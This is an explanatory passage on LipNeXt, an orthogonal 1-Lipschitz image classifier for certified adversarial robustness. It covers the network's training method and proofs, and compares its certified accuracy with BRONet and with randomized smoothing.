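Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built a network from orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. Most earlier 1-Lipschitz networks train an unconstrained matrix and convert it into an orthogonal one each time the network runs during training. For example, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use the formula

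W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

W reverses every direction spanned by the columns of V and leaves perpendicular directions unchanged, so it is a reflection and exactly orthogonal. For a convolution, the BRONet network must apply the formula separately at each spatial frequency of the image, using complex numbers. This takes extra memory and works poorly with fast low-precision arithmetic.

LipNeXt instead updates the orthogonal matrix itself. From the gradient, the optimizer computes a matrix A with Aᵀ = −A and applies

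W ← W · exp(A)

where exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + … is the matrix exponential. The transpose of exp(A) is exp(−A), its inverse, so exp(A) is orthogonal and W remains orthogonal after the step. In two dimensions, exp(A) is a rotation, and a small step rotates W by a small angle.

The full exponential takes too long to compute at every step, but large networks train with small steps, for which the first few terms of its series are enough. When the Frobenius norm of A is below 0.05, Hu and colleagues keep only the terms up to A²/2. For a rotation by an angle θ, this truncation stretches vectors by a factor of about 1 + θ⁴/8. At the cutoff, the stretch is about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per step, so 5,000 such steps would lengthen a vector by about 0.1%. To stop the errors from building up, they reset all singular values to exactly 1 at the end of each pass through the data.

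They also adapted Lookahead, a method that steadies training by periodically moving the weights halfway back towards an earlier value. Averaging two orthogonal matrices would break the constraint (the average of a matrix and its negative, for instance, is zero), so they instead added up the recent A matrices, halved the sum, and applied its exponential to the earlier weights.

### Why a LipNeXt block has Lipschitz constant 1

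For a grid of patches X, each block computes

Z = σ( M·Rᵀ·S( R(X + p) ) + b )

R and M are orthogonal matrices that act on each patch's channels, S is the shift, p is a learned position encoding, and b is a bias. Every step before σ preserves the distance between two inputs X and X′. Adding p or b to both leaves their difference unchanged, S only rearranges the entries of that difference, and R, Rᵀ and M preserve its length.

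The function σ, called β-Abs, replaces a share β of the channels with their absolute values and leaves the others unchanged. Two absolute values are never further apart than the original numbers, so σ cannot increase the distance between two inputs. If the signs agree, σ preserves the distance, so the block's Lipschitz constant is exactly 1. A stack of these blocks therefore also has a Lipschitz bound of 1. The stack has no residual connections to add to the bound, and no normalization layer that divides by a small number.

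β-Abs can do anything that MinMax can. To sort the pair (3, 5), for example, an orthogonal matrix first turns it into the difference −2 and the sum 8, both divided by √2. Taking the absolute value of the difference and reversing the transformation gives (5, 3). In tests on CIFAR-10, β = 0.75 certified 73.2% of images at 36/255, slightly more than the 72.7% for MinMax.

After the last block, L2 pooling treats each channel's grid of values as a vector and replaces it with the vector's length, the square root of the sum of the squared values. The lengths of two vectors never differ by more than the distance between them, so pooling also has bound 1. A feature with strength 1 in just one of 256 patches keeps that strength after pooling, whereas an average scaled to have the same bound would reduce it to 1/16.

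### The shift as a convolution

Hu and colleagues justify the shift operation with Theorem 1, which concerns convolutions that treat each channel separately and wrap around at the edges. Under this theorem, such a convolution preserves distances only if its kernel has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

The printed theorem is slightly too broad because its proof derives an inequality and then treats it as an equality. For example, on a grid three patches wide, a kernel with the entries −1/3, 2/3 and 2/3 in one row also preserves all distances. The theorem holds if a kernel of width k acts on a grid at least 2k − 1 patches wide and high, which covers the usual small kernels on larger grids. The certificates aren't affected, because they depend only on the fact that a shift preserves distances.

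The best version of LipNeXt shifts a quarter of the channels, one sixteenth in each direction. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 85.0%, compared with 62.2% with no channels shifted and 79.0% with all of them shifted. Hu and colleagues suggest that a patch needs some unshifted channels to retain its position.

LipNeXt's combined step RᵀS(RX) is mathematically a convolution, although the LipNeXt paper calls the network convolution-free. Each patch receives its own vector and those of its four neighbours, each multiplied by one of five fixed matrices derived from R. Brau and colleagues likewise describe the shift as a way to emulate a convolution. LipNeXt does avoid learning a separate kernel and the heavy computation needed to make that kernel orthogonal.

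### Results against convolutional networks

The next table compares LipNeXt with BRONet, one of the strongest convolutional Lipschitz networks. Parameter counts are in millions, and clean and certified accuracies are in percent. Networks marked with a plus were also trained on images generated by a diffusion model.

| Data | Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
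| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 64 | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet+ | 68 | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt+ | 512 | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68 | 54.3 | 40.2 | 29.1 | 20.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 64 | 53.3 | 41.3 | 30.5 | 21.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet+ | 68 | 61.6 | 49.1 | 37.7 | 27.2 |
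| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt+ | 512 | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| TinyImageNet | BRONet | 75 | 41.2 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 |
| TinyImageNet | LipNeXt | 64 | 42.5 | 32.0 | 21.8 | 15.2 |
| TinyImageNet | LipNeXt | 256 | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 | 49.3 | 37.6 | 27.9 | 19.6 |
| ImageNet | BRONet+ | 86 | 52.3 | 40.7 | 30.3 | 21.6 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2,000 | 57.0 | 41.2 | not given | not given |

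At similar size, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 0.6 to 3.4 points higher than BRONet's at every listed radius on the three smaller data sets. Extra training images matter more than the architecture, raising BRONet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 7.7 points at 36/255 and 12 points at 108/255. On ImageNet, BRONet trained with generated images comes within half a point of a LipNeXt model about 23 times as large that was trained without them.

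The reported gain of up to 8 points is for ImageNet at radius 1, where certified accuracy rose from 14.2% to 22.4%. The earlier result comes from a LiResNet with 51 million parameters, and the LipNeXt model has about 40 times as many, so the gain reflects both a new design and a much larger model. Size alone probably doesn't explain it, because on TinyImageNet an older Lipschitz network with 1.1 billion parameters reached 23.2% certified accuracy at radius 36/255, compared with 32.0% for the smallest LipNeXt.

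Hu and colleagues trained separate ImageNet models for the two radii. The 2-billion-parameter model trained for radius 1 has a clean accuracy of 41.0%, compared with 57.0% for the one trained for radius 36/255. No single model achieves both the 57.0% clean accuracy and the certified accuracy at radius 1.

Certified accuracy was still rising slowly at the largest model sizes. Doubling the model from 1 to 2 billion parameters added 1.3 percentage points at radius 1 and 0.9 at 36/255. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, quadrupling the width raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding layers stopped helping at 64.

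LipNeXt remained practical to train because it works in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. The 1-billion-parameter model took 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet on eight H100 GPUs, compared with 10.5 minutes for the much smaller BRONet. Brau and colleagues warn that low precision makes the guarantee depend on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. Rounding a large orthogonal matrix to bfloat16 can raise its spectral norm by about 0.3%. With two such matrices in each of 32 blocks, the proven bound could rise by just over 20%.

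### The size of a radius-1 perturbation

An ImageNet image at the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 colour values. A perturbation of Euclidean size 1, spread evenly over all of them, changes each value by about 0.66 of a brightness step (255 steps span zero to full brightness), which is too small for an ordinary image file to store. A perturbation of the same size could instead change 43% of the values by one step each, every value in a 10-by-10-pixel square by about 15 steps, or a single value from zero to full brightness.

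The smaller radius of 36/255 allows a change of 1/255 in each of 1,296 values. These make up 42% of a CIFAR-10 image but less than 1% of an ImageNet image, so the same certified radius is a much weaker guarantee on larger images. Shifting every colour value of an ImageNet image by 8/255, the limit in the CIFAR-10 attacks of Bouri and colleagues, would be a change of Euclidean size 12, far beyond any radius in these results.

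### Randomized smoothing at the same radii

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) lists randomized smoothing alongside Lipschitz networks as the leading certified defences against Euclidean perturbations. If noise of standard deviation σ leaves the most common class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, the certified radius is

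(σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.98 and p_B = 0.02, the radius is about 1.03.

Smoothing also provides a Lipschitz certificate. Brau and colleagues point out that each class's probability, after conversion by Φ⁻¹, changes at a rate of at most 1/σ regardless of the underlying network. Smoothing therefore works with ordinary attention, provided the classifier can recognize very noisy images.

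In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) trained a vision transformer to give similar internal representations to images with different amounts of noise. They certified 51.2% of 500 ImageNet test images at radius 1. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) put a diffusion model in front of another vision transformer to remove the noise, and fine-tuned the transformer on the noise patterns that caused the most harmful denoising errors. They certified 64% at radius 1, with a clean accuracy of 79%, but tested only 100 images, so the 64% has a margin of error of about 9 points. Both results are far above LipNeXt's 22.4%.

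The methods are closer on CIFAR-10. LipNeXt certifies 81.7% of images at radius 0.141, while the smoothed transformer of Lei and colleagues classifies 83.6% of unperturbed images correctly and certifies 73.4% at radius 0.25. At larger radii, smoothing certifies more images. LipNeXt certifies 55.8% at radius 0.424, while the two smoothing methods certify 61.4% and 62.8% at the larger radius of 0.5, the second with a convolutional classifier.

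The main drawback of smoothing is the time it takes. To certify one image, Lei and colleagues' best ImageNet model needed 100,000 noisy copies and 1 minute 41 seconds on one GPU. At that rate, certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take 58 days. Each certificate in these tests also had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, which Hu and colleagues consider too high for security-critical uses.

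### The cost in clean accuracy

LipNeXt is less accurate than ordinary vision transformers, and the gap is much wider on the tasks with 100 or 1,000 classes than on the one with ten. On ImageNet, its best clean accuracy is 57.0%, which is 24 points below that of an ordinary vision transformer that Lei and colleagues also used. That model's accuracy of 81.35% is itself well below the best. On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt reaches 92.7%, while the ordinarily trained ViT-B in the experiments of Yudin and colleagues reached 98.6%. On CIFAR-100, the figures are 63.6% and 91.1%. ViT-B was pretrained on ImageNet, so the Lipschitz constraint accounts for only part of the two CIFAR gaps.

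### Has a transformer matched convolutional networks?

Brau and colleagues judged that no transformer has been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional models, and this holds for Lipschitz networks that keep attention. CertViT's 33.1% on CIFAR-10 is less than half of BRONet's 78.3% at the same radius, and it depends on a missing bound for layer normalization. LoFAST certified 3.0% at the smaller radius of 0.1.

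Brau and colleagues' judgement was about Lipschitz-bounded layers and does not hold for certification in general. Smoothed vision transformers with ordinary attention have the highest certified accuracies at radius 1 on ImageNet, although smoothing gives a different kind of guarantee.

If LipNeXt counted as a transformer, the judgement would also be wrong for Lipschitz networks, because LipNeXt matches or exceeds the best convolutional results. The case for counting it rests on work such as MetaFormer (2022), which found that simple operations without learned parameters can mix patches well enough for good accuracy. On this view, attention is one of several ways to mix patches, and the overall design matters more. Menon and colleagues accordingly call LipShiFT a vision transformer.

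LipNeXt is a weaker candidate. It is more accurately described as a convolutional network with some transformer features, because its mixing step is a constrained convolution and it has no attention, residual connections or layer normalization. Hu and colleagues say only that they drew on transformer-era design. LipNeXt's results therefore don't show that attention can be certified.

The difference also matters for other uses of transformers, such as processing text. Attention combines tokens according to their content, while a shift moves the same channels by the same distance for every input. A network that shifts by one position per layer would need 500 layers to bring in a word from 500 positions earlier. Neither group tested its network on language.
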